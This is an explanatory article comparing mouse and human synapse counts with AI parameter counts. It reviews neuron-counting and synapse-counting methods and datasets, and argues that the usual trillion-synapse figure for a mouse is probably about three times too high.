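# Synapse counts of the mouse and human brain as reference points for AI model size

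## What is counted and what it is compared with

Synapses are the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to one another. The usual figures are about 100 trillion in a human brain and about one trillion in a house mouse brain. People who forecast AI progress often compare these totals with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) in an AI model. A model with as many parameters as a given brain has synapses has reached parameter parity with that brain. Forecasters use the brain as an anchor because nobody knows in advance how large an artificial system must be to do what a mouse or a person does, but anatomists can count the synapses in brains that already do it.

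### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a signalling cell that receives signals mostly on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal, a brief electrical pulse, down a longer fibre called the axon. The axon makes contact with many other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the pulse opens channels that let calcium into the end of the axon, and the calcium makes small sacs fuse with the cell membrane and release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into a gap about 20 nanometres wide. Receptor molecules on the far side bind the chemical, which changes the voltage of the receiving neuron. Some synapses move that voltage towards the threshold at which the neuron fires a pulse of its own, and others move it away. Input from one synapse is rarely enough to make a neuron fire, so in effect the neuron adds up the input from many synapses and fires if the sum is large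 enough. A typical neuron's axon forms several thousand synapses, though some types of neuron form far fewer.

Synapses differ in strength. The physiologist Bernard Katz defined strength as the product of three quantities: the number of sites that can release a sac, the probability that a site does so when a pulse arrives, and the voltage response to a single sac. A synapse with 4 sites, a release probability of 0.25 and a response of 0.5 millivolts per sac changes the next neuron's voltage by 0.5 millivolts on average. Doubling the release probability doubles the average effect of a pulse. Activity changes these quantities for seconds, hours or longer, and neuroscientists believe that the long-lasting changes are how brains learn and remember. This adjustable strength is the basis for the comparison with AI.

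### Weights and parameters

An artificial neuron, or unit, is a calculation. It multiplies each input number by a separate number called a weight, then adds up the products and one more number called the bias. It passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. Its output becomes an input to other units.

Take a network in which three inputs all connect to two output units. With *f* for the fixed function, the outputs are

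y₁ = f(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃ + b₁)

y₂ = f(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + w₂₃x₃ + b₂)

There are eight parameters, with one weight for each of the six connections and one bias for each of the two output units. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 0, the first unit's weights are 0.5, −1 and 3, and its bias is 2. The sum is 0.5 − 2 + 0 + 2, so the output is 0.5. If the correct output was 1, training raises w₁₁, w₁₂ and b₁ a little, because raising any of them would have brought the output closer to 1. It leaves w₁₃ unchanged, because the third input was zero and so its weight had no effect. Training a large model means making many such small corrections to far more parameters.

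The natural counterpart of a weight is a synapse. Each belongs to one connection, sets how much the sender affects the receiver, and changes with learning. A neuron corresponds to a unit, and networks have far fewer units than parameters. The difference is small in the toy network, which has five inputs and outputs in total and eight parameters, but the number of weights grows with the product of the two layer sizes. Connecting 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs takes a million weights and only 1,000 biases. A bias roughly corresponds to a neuron's firing threshold, but biases hardly affect the total except in very small networks. Comparing a model's parameters with the 86 billion neurons of a human brain therefore means comparing the connections in one network with the units in another.

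So far, the comparison rests only on synapses and parameters having similar positions and roles. How many parameters one synapse is equivalent to is disputed, and the number a forecaster picks, called the exchange rate, can affect the comparison more than any error in the synapse count.

### How many neurons there are

Neuron counts are still useful for checking any synapse total, because dividing the total by the number of neurons should give a believable number of synapses per neuron. The standard figures are about 71 million neurons for the house mouse, including about 14 million in the cerebral cortex (the outer part of the brain), and 86 billion for a human, including 16 billion in the cortex.

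The human neuron count is recent. Textbooks long gave 100 billion, usually without a reference. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, recalls an informal survey of senior neuroscientists two years earlier. Most believed that science had settled the number, but none could name an original source for it. The closest to an original source was a 1988 compilation in which Williams and Herrup added up partial counts and got about 85 billion.

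Counting neurons in thin slices is difficult because their density varies so much across the brain. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent avoided this problem with the isotropic fractionator, a method that breaks down the tissue before counting. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues, 2015) describes its use on mice. The researchers cut each preserved brain into a few large parts, weighed them, and ground each part in detergent until only a suspension of loose cell nuclei remained. They added a dye that makes DNA glow, brought the liquid to a known volume, shook it to spread the nuclei evenly, and counted the nuclei in four small samples under a microscope. Multiplying nuclei per millilitre by the volume gives the number of cells. They then added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei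 for it to find what share were neurons. For example, if 10 millilitres of liquid hold 3 million nuclei per millilitre and 60 percent of them carry the marker, the tissue contained 18 million neurons.

This works only if no cells are lost and every cell has exactly one nucleus. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, which applies the method to fish, states both assumptions. Some groups of neurons also lack the marker, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a count in carnivores, treats them as too small to affect totals for large brain structures. Two other research groups have compared the method with stereology, which estimates three-dimensional quantities from sampled thin sections, and got similar results, so the technique itself is probably not the weakest point.

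The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is weak because it is an average over only four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked backwards from the published mean, spread and range to the four individual counts: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With so few data points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Their counts were between 62 and 72 billion, all lower than the lowest of the men's, and put the true average somewhere from 61 to 73 billion. Goriely finds that differences in brain weight, sex and age don't satisfactorily explain the gap between the two groups, leaves open the possibility of systematic errors that differ between experiments, and concludes that nobody knows the number of neurons in the human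 brain.

The spread is even wider for the cortex. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individual brains in each study differed by 100 percent or more. In the four men, the cortex made up 82 percent of the brain's mass but held 19 percent of its neurons. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, made up a tenth of the mass and held 69 billion neurons.

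The mouse figure comes from the same laboratory's comparison of six rodent species, *Cellular scaling rules for rodent brains* (Herculano-Houzel, Mota and Lent, 2006). Large mouse atlases published since then take the whole-brain total as an input, so they don't independently confirm it. *A method to estimate the cellular composition of the mouse brain* (Rodarie, Verasztó and colleagues, 2022) distributes the older total over regions. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) scales its own densities so that the neurons add up to 70.89 million, with 12.6 million in the cortex. There was also little data for checking individual regions in 2018, when *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain* (Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues) found neuron numbers for about 4 percent of them, and the estimates often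 differed by as much as threefold.

The 19 young male mice in the 2015 study averaged 47.5 million neurons, well below 71 million, with 9.9 million in the cortex. Individual totals ranged from 38.9 million to 63.6 million. These totals leave out the olfactory bulb, but so do the laboratory's earlier rodent totals, and the bulb would add only about 3 million. All 19 mice came from one strain, and other strains may well have more neurons. Still, 71 million is better treated as a convention than as a measurement accurate to two digits.

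### Two round numbers

Synapse totals are even less certain than neuron counts. They are usually given as powers of ten, where 10¹² is a trillion and 10¹⁴ is 100 trillion. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so these two figures are two orders apart. If a figure of 10¹⁴ is right to within an order of magnitude, the true value is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. Smaller gaps are fractions of an order, found by taking the base-ten logarithm of the ratio. The ends of Goriely's range for neurons, 61 and 99 billion, differ by a factor of 1.6, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. Common estimates for synapses in the adult human brain run from 1 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁴, a factor of five, or 0.7 orders.

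Neither 10¹² nor 10¹⁴ is a direct count of a whole brain. Nobody has gone through an entire mouse brain synapse by synapse, let alone a human one. Verasztó and colleagues point out that no mouse brain yet has a complete map even of its individual cells, and a cell is far easier to find than a synapse. Both totals are extrapolations, each with its own history, and they do not fit together very well:

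| | House mouse | Human | Human ÷ mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, whole brain | 71 million | 86 billion | about 1,200 |
| Neurons, cortex | 14 million | 16 billion | about 1,100 |
| Synapses, usual round figure | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| Synapses per neuron | about 14,000 | about 1,200 | about 0.08 |

On these figures, the average mouse neuron has twelve times as many synapses as the average human one. Some of that difference could come from the cerebellum, which holds about 80 percent of human neurons and about 59 percent of mouse neurons. Nearly all human cerebellar neurons are small granule cells that receive only a handful of inputs each. But even if the cerebellum contributed no synapses at all, the remaining neurons would have about 34,000 synapses each in the mouse and 5,900 in the human, still nearly a sixfold gap. Mouse neurons could be that much more densely connected, but it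 is more likely that at least one of the round numbers is off by several times. The lower 2015 count of mouse neurons makes the mismatch worse, since it spreads the same trillion synapses over fewer cells.

Getting from anatomy to a statement about AI takes several steps. An anatomist counts the synapses in a small block of tissue and divides by its volume, which gives the synaptic density, usually in synapses per cubic micrometre (one per cubic micrometre is a billion per cubic millimetre). Someone then multiplies the density by the volume of the brain, or does so region by region, to get a total. A forecaster multiplies that total by the exchange rate:

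parameters needed = synaptic density × brain volume × parameters per synapse

Finally, the forecaster asks when AI models will reach that size, or converts the synapse count into a computing power requirement by also assuming how often each synapse is active and how many arithmetic operations each signal is equivalent to.

The steps are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. How far an error shifts the date of parameter parity depends on how fast models grow. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest models became ten times larger every two years. An error of 0.2 orders of magnitude, the size of the disagreement over the human neuron count, would shift the date by about five months. A fivefold error in the synapse total would shift it by about 17 months, and counting ten parameters per synapse instead of one would shift it by two years.

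## How synapses are counted in a small piece of brain

Because synaptic density varies from place to place, a careful estimate of a synapse total multiplies density by volume region by region and adds up the products:

total = (density₁ × volume₁) + (density₂ × volume₂) + …

A region of 10 mm³ with one synapse per µm³ holds 10 billion synapses, and a region of 20 mm³ with half that density also holds 10 billion.

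Volumes are fairly easy to measure, but synapse density is hard, because the contact zone of a typical synapse is about a quarter of a micrometre across and reliably identifying one takes an electron microscope. Imaging one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took five automated electron microscopes almost six months and produced two petabytes of data. *On human nanoscale synaptome* extrapolates that 500 mm³, roughly the size of a whole mouse brain, would require an exabyte (a thousand petabytes) of storage. At the same pace, imaging that volume with five microscopes would take about 250 years. Anatomists therefore measure density in small samples and extrapolate, using three main methods.

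### Counting in pairs of thin sections

Stereology needs only a few thin slices of tissue. The anatomist fixes the tissue with chemicals, stains it with heavy metals that darken the membranes, sets it in resin, cuts it into sections less than a tenth of a micrometre thick and photographs them. A synapse shows up as two parallel membranes with dark material along them.

Counting the synapses in one section and dividing by the section's volume gives a density that is far too high, because a synapse is taller than a section is thick and so appears in several sections in a row.

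Suppose the true density is one synapse per µm³, every synapse is 0.3 µm tall, and the anatomist looks at 100 µm² of a section 0.07 µm thick. The section cuts through every synapse that reaches into it from above or below, which comes to 100 × (0.3 + 0.07) = 37 synapses. The section's volume is 7 µm³, so the naive density is 37 ÷ 7, or 5.3 per µm³. The error grows with synapse height, because taller synapses appear in more sections.

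Stereologists avoid this with a pair of neighbouring sections called a disector. They count a synapse only if it appears in one section and not in the next. However tall it is, a synapse has only one top, so it passes this test once in a whole stack of sections. In the example, 30 of the 37 synapses continue into the next section and 7 do not. The density is

density = synapses counted ÷ (area × distance between sections) = 7 ÷ (100 × 0.07) = 1 per µm³

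The result would be the same if the synapses were 0.2 µm or 0.6 µm tall.

Seven synapses are too few for a reliable estimate. If synapses are scattered at random, the relative error from chance is about one divided by the square root of the count, or 38 percent for 7 synapses and 8 percent for 140. Anatomists therefore use many pairs of sections, ideally placed at random throughout the region.

Anatomists also need a rule for synapses that cross the edge of the counted area, because counting all of them overestimates the density and counting none underestimates it. They usually use a counting frame in which some edges are exclusion edges. They leave out any synapse that touches an exclusion edge and count those that cross only the other edges. If such frames covered the whole tissue side by side, each synapse would be counted in exactly one of them.

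The main weakness of stereology is that some synapses are hard to recognize. A synapse cut at a right angle to its membranes is easy to see, but one cut parallel to them looks like a grey smudge, and two sections may not be enough to identify it. The measured density therefore depends partly on how the anatomist treats doubtful cases.

### Counting in a solid block

Volume electron microscopy uses an unbroken stack of hundreds of sections instead of the pair, so the anatomist can follow every synapse from beginning to end. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, applied it to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. They took 12 blocks from its CA1 region in four adult male mice, with four blocks from each of three layers. All the blocks were neuropil, the tissue between the cell bodies and blood vessels,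 where most synapses are.

For each block, a beam of gallium ions shaved 20 nanometres off the surface, an electron microscope photographed the fresh face, and the machine repeated the cycle 201 to 377 times. When a synapse was hard to recognise from one direction, the researchers could re-slice the stack of images on a computer and view it from another. They classed a synapse as excitatory (pushing the next neuron towards firing) if the dark material on the receiving side was thick, and as inhibitory if it was thin.

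They corrected the volume for shrinkage before calculating the density. Each image covered 10.24 × 7.68 µm, and the average stack of 276 slices was 5.53 µm deep, so the average block measured about 435 µm³ under the microscope. Preparing the tissue had shrunk it to 95.08 percent of its original length in every direction, which left 0.9508³, or 0.8595, of its original volume. The block's original volume was therefore 435 ÷ 0.8595, or about 506 µm³.

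The 12 blocks totaled 6,068 µm³, and the counting frames inside them totaled 4,905 µm³, about the volume of a cube 17 µm on a side. The frames contained 10,460 synapses, or 2.13 per µm³. Without the shrinkage correction, the density would have been 2.48 per µm³, which is 16 percent too high.

Of these synapses, 95.6 percent were excitatory. The density of excitatory synapses averaged 1.60, 2.31 and 2.49 per µm³ in the three layers, and 2.13 over all three. The last figure equals the density for all synapses only by coincidence, because the two were averaged differently. Dividing the total number of excitatory synapses by the total volume gives 2.04 per µm³, which is lower because this method gives more weight to larger blocks, and those happened to be less dense.

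The standard deviation between blocks was 0.64, or 30 percent of the average. A density estimated from one or two blocks of this size could easily be off by that much, even if the researchers recognised every synapse correctly.

Frames also exclude many synapses. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, a study of the human entorhinal cortex (a region next to the hippocampus), used the same kind of microscope on 63 blocks. The researchers identified 12,974 synapses but kept only 8,605 after removing incomplete ones and those touching an exclusion edge.

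Some evidence suggests that stereology and volume electron microscopy agree. In the middle layer of the three that Santuy and colleagues studied, earlier work on rats had found 2.2 synapses per µm³ from three-dimensional reconstructions, and stereological studies had found about the same. Santuy and colleagues found 2.4 in mice. The comparison is between different species, but the difference of around 10 percent is small next to the disagreements in the cortex.

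### Counting glowing spots

Neither method can cover a whole brain. A light microscope can, but it normally can't make out individual synapses in dense tissue. Fluorescent labelling gets around this by making a protein found at synapses glow.

Santuy and colleagues used mice with two such labels. The mice were genetically altered so that their own PSD95 and SAP102, two proteins that help hold receptors in place at excitatory synapses, carried fluorescent tags of different colours. The researchers cut the brains into sections 18 µm thick, photographed whole sections with a light microscope and used software to detect the glowing spots. The hippocampal measurements used one section from each of 16 mice.

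Some synapses contain both proteins and glow in both colours, so adding up the two counts would count them twice. If P and S are the densities of spots for the two proteins, T is the total without double counting, and *c* is the share of T that has both, then

T = P + S − cT, so T = (P + S) ÷ (1 + c)

In the hippocampus, P was 109.8 spots per 100 µm², S was 105.2 and *c* was 0.64, which gives about 131.

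This is a density per area, but a synapse total needs a density per volume. The researchers had measured both in the same three layers, so they divided the excitatory synapses per µm³ from the electron microscope by the spots per 100 µm² from the light microscope. The ratio was 0.0150, 0.0159 and 0.0177 in the three layers, with an average of 0.0162. This means the light microscope found as many spots as there are excitatory synapses in a slice about 0.6 µm thick.

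They then took published spot densities for 113 areas of the mouse brain and multiplied each by 0.0162. One nucleus of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, had 110 spots per 100 µm², which converts to 1.8 synapses per µm³. Another had 20 spots, or 0.3 synapses per µm³. The highest densities were in the hippocampus, the neocortex (the layered outer part of the brain) and the areas that process smell. They estimated 1.4 to 1.9 synapses per µm³ for the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch.

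Santuy and colleagues present all of these as minimum densities. The labels miss inhibitory synapses, because these have neither protein. That makes little difference in CA1, where only 4.4 percent of the synapses were inhibitory, but it matters more where inhibitory synapses are more common. The labels also miss any excitatory synapse that has other proteins instead. The researchers expect that labelling a related protein, PSD93, would reveal some of these. Nobody knows what share of excitatory synapses lack both labelled proteins in each region, so the method gives no upper limit.

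The cerebellum figures fit this interpretation. The converted density for the mouse cerebellar cortex was 0.5 to 0.6 synapses per µm³, while an earlier count in one layer of the rat cerebellar cortex gave 0.8.

But the argument for a lower bound assumes that 0.0162 also holds outside the hippocampus. The light microscope blurs spots so that they look larger than the synapses behind them, merges neighbours into a single spot, and can miss small synapses. The ratio corrects for these errors as they occur in CA1. If spots merge less often in another region, or if its synapses are larger and easier to detect, there will be more spots for the same number of synapses. Multiplying by 0.0162 then gives too high a density, and the "minimum" could be above the true value.

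In the hippocampal data, the layer with the largest excitatory synapses, 0.063 µm² on average, had the lowest ratio, and the layer with the smallest, 0.042 µm², had the highest. One would expect this pattern if larger synapses were easier to see, but three layers are too few to establish a trend, and the densities behind the ratios vary too much from block to block.

### Two cubic millimetres of cortex

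Since 2024, two teams have published counts of every synapse that software could find in about a cubic millimetre of cortex. These samples are roughly 200,000 times the volume that Santuy and colleagues counted, so chance differences between tiny blocks have little effect on the counts. The samples also include everything in the tissue, not only neuropil.

The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a project to map the connections and the activity of the same neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a block from one male mouse that measured 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 mm in the living animal, or 0.93 mm³. The team cut it into sections about 40 nanometres thick and trained a neural network to mark synapses in the images. The network found 524 million synapses, or 0.57 per µm³. The team had to divide the block into two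 parts, which held 186 million and 337 million synapses (the counts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

To check the network, people marked all 8,611 synapses in 70 small pieces of the block. They estimated that 96 percent of the network's detections were real and that it found 89 percent of the real synapses. The corrected total is 524 million × 0.96 ÷ 0.89, or 565 million, and the corrected density is 0.61 per µm³.

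The human sample is a slab of temporal cortex, from the side of the brain. Surgeons removed it from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach diseased tissue beneath it. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, cut it into 5,019 sections. Cutting compressed the tissue by 28 percent in one direction, and after correcting for this they give the volume as 1.05 mm³. Using the compressed volume would have made the calculated synapse density 39 percent higher.

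Their software detected 149,871,669 synapses, or 0.14 per µm³. The team followed a selection of axons by hand and found that the software had missed 11 percent of excitatory and 35 percent of inhibitory synapses, and that about 3 percent of its detections were false. Their adjusted total is 152.8 million, a third of them inhibitory.

That adjustment looks small given the reported error rates. Removing the false detections leaves about 145 million synapses. If these are at most 89 percent of the real synapses, the sample holds at least 163 million. Even then, the density is only about 0.16 synapses per µm³.

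The tissue looked normal under a light microscope, but the researchers cannot rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or the drugs used to treat it. Fluorescent labels for excitatory synapses would miss about a third of the synapses in tissue like this, because so many are inhibitory.

### Why the figures for mouse cortex disagree

The MICrONS block has 0.57 synapses per µm³. The fluorescence estimate for mouse somatosensory cortex is roughly three times as high, at 1.4 to 1.9 per µm³. The true gap is slightly wider, because only the MICrONS figure includes inhibitory synapses.

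Errors by the MICrONS network explain little of this gap, since correcting for them raises the density only from 0.57 to 0.61. The correction may be somewhat too small, because some synapses could have been lost in damaged or error-prone regions. The team did not try to trace cells where the images were badly aligned or tissue was missing, and cell fragments near the top and bottom of the cortex often contain errors. But these losses would have to exceed half of all the synapses in the block to close the gap.

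Some of the difference comes from what the volume includes. Neuropil is denser in synapses than whole tissue, which also includes cell bodies and blood vessels that contain few synapses. The MICrONS block includes both. According to *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, which analyses the larger part of the block, it also extends into the white matter, the layer of long-distance axons under the cortex. If 20 percent of the block were something other than neuropil, the density in the neuropil would be 0.61 ÷ 0.8, or 0.76. At 30 percent it would be 0.87. For the density to reach even 1.4, 56 percent of the block would have to be something other than neuropil.

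For comparison, cell bodies and blood vessels made up about 11 percent of the human sample. The share must be higher in the mouse, because its cortex has nearly ten times as many neurons per cubic millimetre, but a share above half is hard to believe.

The two figures also describe different areas, one for vision and one for touch. But Santuy and colleagues found that spot densities were fairly uniform across the neocortex, so a threefold difference between two of its areas would be surprising. Both sets of mice were young adult males.

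That leaves the conversion from spots to synapses, and there is a direct count that tests it. Two earlier studies used volume electron microscopy on the neuropil of the somatosensory cortex in young rats and found 0.87 to 0.89 synapses per µm³. Santuy and colleagues suggest that species or age could explain why their own estimate for mice is higher. But the rat figure is very close to what the MICrONS block implies once cell bodies and white matter are taken out:

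| Cortex | Density (synapses per µm³) |
|---|---|
| Mouse visual, whole tissue, as detected | 0.57 |
| Mouse visual, whole tissue, corrected for detection errors | 0.61 |
| Mouse visual, neuropil, if 20 to 30 percent of the block is something else | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Young rat somatosensory, neuropil, direct count | 0.87 to 0.89 |
| Mouse somatosensory, converted from fluorescent spots | 1.4 to 1.9 |

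The most likely explanation is that 0.0162 is about double the correct value for the cortex, but the stereological evidence is mixed. Santuy and colleagues note that two earlier stereological studies of mouse neocortex found lower densities than theirs, and one found higher. In 2020 they were working on a direct count by volume electron microscopy in adult mouse somatosensory cortex, which would settle the question. Until such a count replaces the conversion, the fluorescence data are better for comparing regions than for estimating absolute densities.

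### Human densities and synapses per neuron

A similar gap exists in human tissue, and fluorescence does not explain it. Counts and volumes from the study of the entorhinal cortex work out to 0.52, 0.46 and 0.49 synapses per µm³ in three layers. *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain*, a study of the small round deposits that build up in ageing brains, reports 0.33 to 0.47 per µm³ in people with these deposits, measured in blocks that contained none. The sample from the temporal cortex has only 0.16, even after correction for missed synapses.

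Excluding cell bodies and blood vessels raises the synapse density of the temporal cortex sample to about 0.17 or 0.18. The sample also includes some white matter, but white matter would have to make up well over half of it for the rest to reach 0.5, and the sample spans all six layers of the cortex. Differences between brain regions and between people may explain part of the gap. Sample selection may also contribute, since anatomists choose clean pieces of neuropil for tiny blocks. The software may also have missed more synapses than the hand-checked axons suggest.

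Differences in tissue preparation seem a less likely cause. In the study of deposits, tissue from the same person showed no difference in density when prepared with two procedures. But both procedures used chemical fixation. *BRAINCELL modelling platform for stochastic nanoscale organisation and dynamic extracellular signalling* cites evidence that chemical fixation distorts the finest structures and the space between cells. If that space shrinks before anyone measures the tissue, a later correction for shrinkage will not account for it, and every density measured this way will be too high.

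The synapse density of human cortical neuropil is currently uncertain by about a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than twice the uncertainty in the number of human neurons.

Comparing the two large samples by synapses per neuron is more reliable, because the volume cancels out. The human sample has about 150 million detected synapses and 16,087 neurons, or 9,300 per neuron. The larger part of the MICrONS block has 337 million synapses and 84,035 separately reconstructed neurons, or about 4,000 per neuron. Correcting for missed synapses would raise both figures, the human one by more.

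The usual round totals for whole brains imply the opposite, that mouse neurons have more synapses than human neurons. Outside the cerebellum, these totals come to about 34,000 synapses per neuron in the mouse and 5,900 in the human. The mouse figure is eight times what MICrONS found in the visual cortex, and the human figure is below the count in the temporal cortex. The mouse total of a trillion synapses therefore looks more doubtful than the human total.

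## Estimating the total for a house mouse

A mouse brain has a volume of roughly 500 mm³, or 5 × 10¹¹ µm³, so it would need an average of about 2 synapses per µm³ to hold 10¹² synapses. Santuy and colleagues found 2.13 per µm³ in the hippocampus, but they counted only neuropil, and the hippocampus is one of the densest regions. To reach 10¹², the whole brain would have to average nearly that density, even though it also contains cell bodies, blood vessels and thick bundles of axons with hardly any synapses in them.

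A smaller brain would need an even higher synapse density to reach a trillion. *Connectomes*, a review of brain-mapping databases, puts the mouse brain's weight at 0.4 grams. Brain tissue is slightly denser than water, so this corresponds to about 385 mm³, and a trillion synapses would need 2.6 per µm³. The only volume that makes a trillion look easy to reach comes from *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 proposal by Abbott, Bock and colleagues to map every connection in a mouse brain. It describes the tissue as "nearly a cubic centimeter". A full cubic centimetre would hold 10¹² synapses at one per µm³, but that is twice the usual volume, and the paper was describing the scale of an engineering project.

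### Adding up the regions

Nobody has measured synaptic density in every region with an electron microscope, so a regional sum has to mix direct counts with densities converted from fluorescent spots. The sum below uses round volumes that are close to those in standard mouse brain atlases and total 500 mm³.

| Region | Volume (mm³) | Low density (per µm³) | High density (per µm³) | Low total (billions) | High total (billions) |
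|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | 120 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 72 | 228 |
| Hippocampus | 30 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 36 | 63 |
| Cerebellum | 60 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 30 | 48 |
| Everything else | 290 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 87 | 522 |
| Whole brain | 500 | 0.45 | 1.7 | 225 | 861 |

For the neocortex, the low density is the corrected MICrONS figure for whole tissue, and the high density is the top of the fluorescence range. For the hippocampus, the low density is that of the sparsest CA1 layer, 1.6, minus an assumed quarter for cell bodies, blood vessels and white matter. The high density is the average of all the CA1 blocks. For the cerebellum, the low density is the lower converted fluorescence figure, and the high density is the direct count in one layer of the rat cerebellar cortex.

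"Everything else" is the largest row and the least reliable. It includes the areas that process smell, which are among the densest in the brain, along with the brainstem and most of the white matter. Its two densities, 0.3 and 1.8, are the values Santuy and colleagues reported for two nuclei of the thalamus. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the total comes from this row and the neocortex.

The range runs from 225 to 861 billion synapses, which is below a trillion. The true total could be higher because the fluorescent labels miss inhibitory synapses. If the missing synapses added a fifth to the neocortex and to everything else, the high total would rise by 150 billion and just pass a trillion. But this would require the neocortex to have more than three times the synapse density of the MICrONS block, and the brainstem and white matter to be as dense as one of the richer nuclei of the thalamus.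 With a brain of 385 mm³ instead of 500, all the totals would fall by 23 percent.

The true value is probably in the lower half of the range. If the entire brain were as dense as the MICrONS block, at 0.61 synapses per µm³, it would hold 305 billion synapses. Most of the brain should be sparser than the block, because the neocortex is among the densest regions in the fluorescence data, which are most reliable for ranking regions. Higher densities in the hippocampus and olfactory areas should offset some of the difference.

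### The Blue Brain model of the neocortex

A computer model gives a separate figure for the neocortex. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate rodent brain tissue, built it from two kinds of data that anatomists usually study separately. The first kind shows which regions send axons to which others. Researchers inject one region with a virus that makes the neurons there produce a fluorescent protein, and the glow shows where their axons end. This gives an average over many neurons. The second kind follows single axons through the whole brain, which shows the combination of regions each neuron reaches, but only for a small number of neurons.

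Reimann, Gevaert and colleagues (2019) combined the two in *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome*. The regional data came from the Allen Institute in Seattle and the single axons from the MouseLight project at the Janelia research campus, according to the team's conference abstract, *Modelling the micro-structure of the mouse whole-neocortex connectome*. By comparing the datasets, the team found a rule that predicts the targets of individual axons from the regional averages, and used it to generate a statistical map of connections between individual neurons across the whole neocortex. The map is a "null model" because other researchers can use it as a baseline. Its general rules cannot explain any pattern that appears in a real circuit but not in the model.

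The model has about 10 million neurons and nearly 90 billion synapses, or about 9,000 per neuron. Spread over 120 mm³, that is 0.75 synapses per µm³, a little above the MICrONS density and less than half the fluorescence estimate. The model assigns synapses to neurons instead of finding them in tissue, so its total is not a third measurement and is only as good as the densities and axon data used to build it. It does show that a team aiming for realistic wiring of the whole neocortex could build it with about 0.1 trillion synapses.

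The model has 9,000 synapses per neuron, while the MICrONS block has about 4,000. Neurons are more densely packed in the block. If its synapses are spread evenly, the larger part has a volume of about 0.6 mm³, so its 84,035 neurons have a density of 140,000 per mm³, compared with about 83,000 in the model. Visual cortex may be more densely packed than the neocortex on average. The model's figure of 10 million neurons may also be too low.

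*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* describes a similar model of the touch area in young rats. It has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, including those from other areas, or about 3,400 synapses per neuron, which is close to the MICrONS figure.

These ratios allow a second estimate of the whole-brain total that doesn't use volumes. About 29 million of the mouse's 71 million neurons are outside the cerebellum. With 3,400 to 9,000 synapses each, they would have 99 to 261 billion synapses. Adding the 30 to 48 billion in the cerebellum gives roughly 130 to 310 billion. This assumes that neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum have about as many synapses as cortical neurons. Some certainly have more, so the estimate could be too low.

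Together, these estimates suggest that a mouse brain has around 300 billion synapses, though the true number could be half or twice that. The usual figure of 10¹² is probably about three times too high. Using 300 billion instead also removes most of the mismatch with humans in synapses per neuron outside the cerebellum. The mouse figure falls from 34,000 to about 10,000, compared with 5,900 for a human at the usual total.

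### Where the trillion may have come from

Most people who quote a trillion synapses for a mouse have copied it, directly or not, from a popular online table of animals ranked by their number of neurons. The table gives synapse totals for only a few mammals, and they are hard to reconcile:

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| House mouse | 71 million | 1 × 10¹² | 14,000 |
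| Brown rat | 200 million | 4.48 × 10¹¹ | 2,200 |
| Cat | 760 million | 1 × 10¹³ | 13,000 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1,700 |

The comparison with the rat is the clearest sign that something is wrong with the table's figures. The rat, a close relative of the mouse, has a larger brain and almost three times as many neurons, yet the table gives it less than half as many synapses. If both figures were right, a mouse neuron would have, on average, over six times as many synapses as a rat neuron. But direct counts in tissue give about the same synaptic density for rat and mouse cortex.

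The rat figure probably comes from work at IBM on simulating a brain's cortex with a supercomputer. Ananthanarayanan (2009) lists the sizes of several brains as targets for such simulations, along with the target of SyNAPSE, a US defence research programme to build brain-like hardware:

| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 16 million | 128 billion | 8,000 |
| Rat | 55 million | 442 billion | 8,000 |
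| SyNAPSE target | 100 million | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| Cat | 763 million | 6.1 trillion | 8,000 |
| Human | 20 billion | 200 trillion | 10,000 |

The last column, synapses per neuron, is calculated from the other two. It comes to 8,000, to within half a percent, for all three species, even though their neuron counts differ by a factor of almost 50. Independent measurements would not agree that closely, so someone must have calculated the synapse totals by multiplying each neuron count by 8,000.

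The neuron counts are also too low for whole brains. A mouse brain has 71 million neurons, about 14 million of them in the cortex, so the count of 16 million can only refer to the cortex or something close to it. The same is true of the human count of 20 billion.

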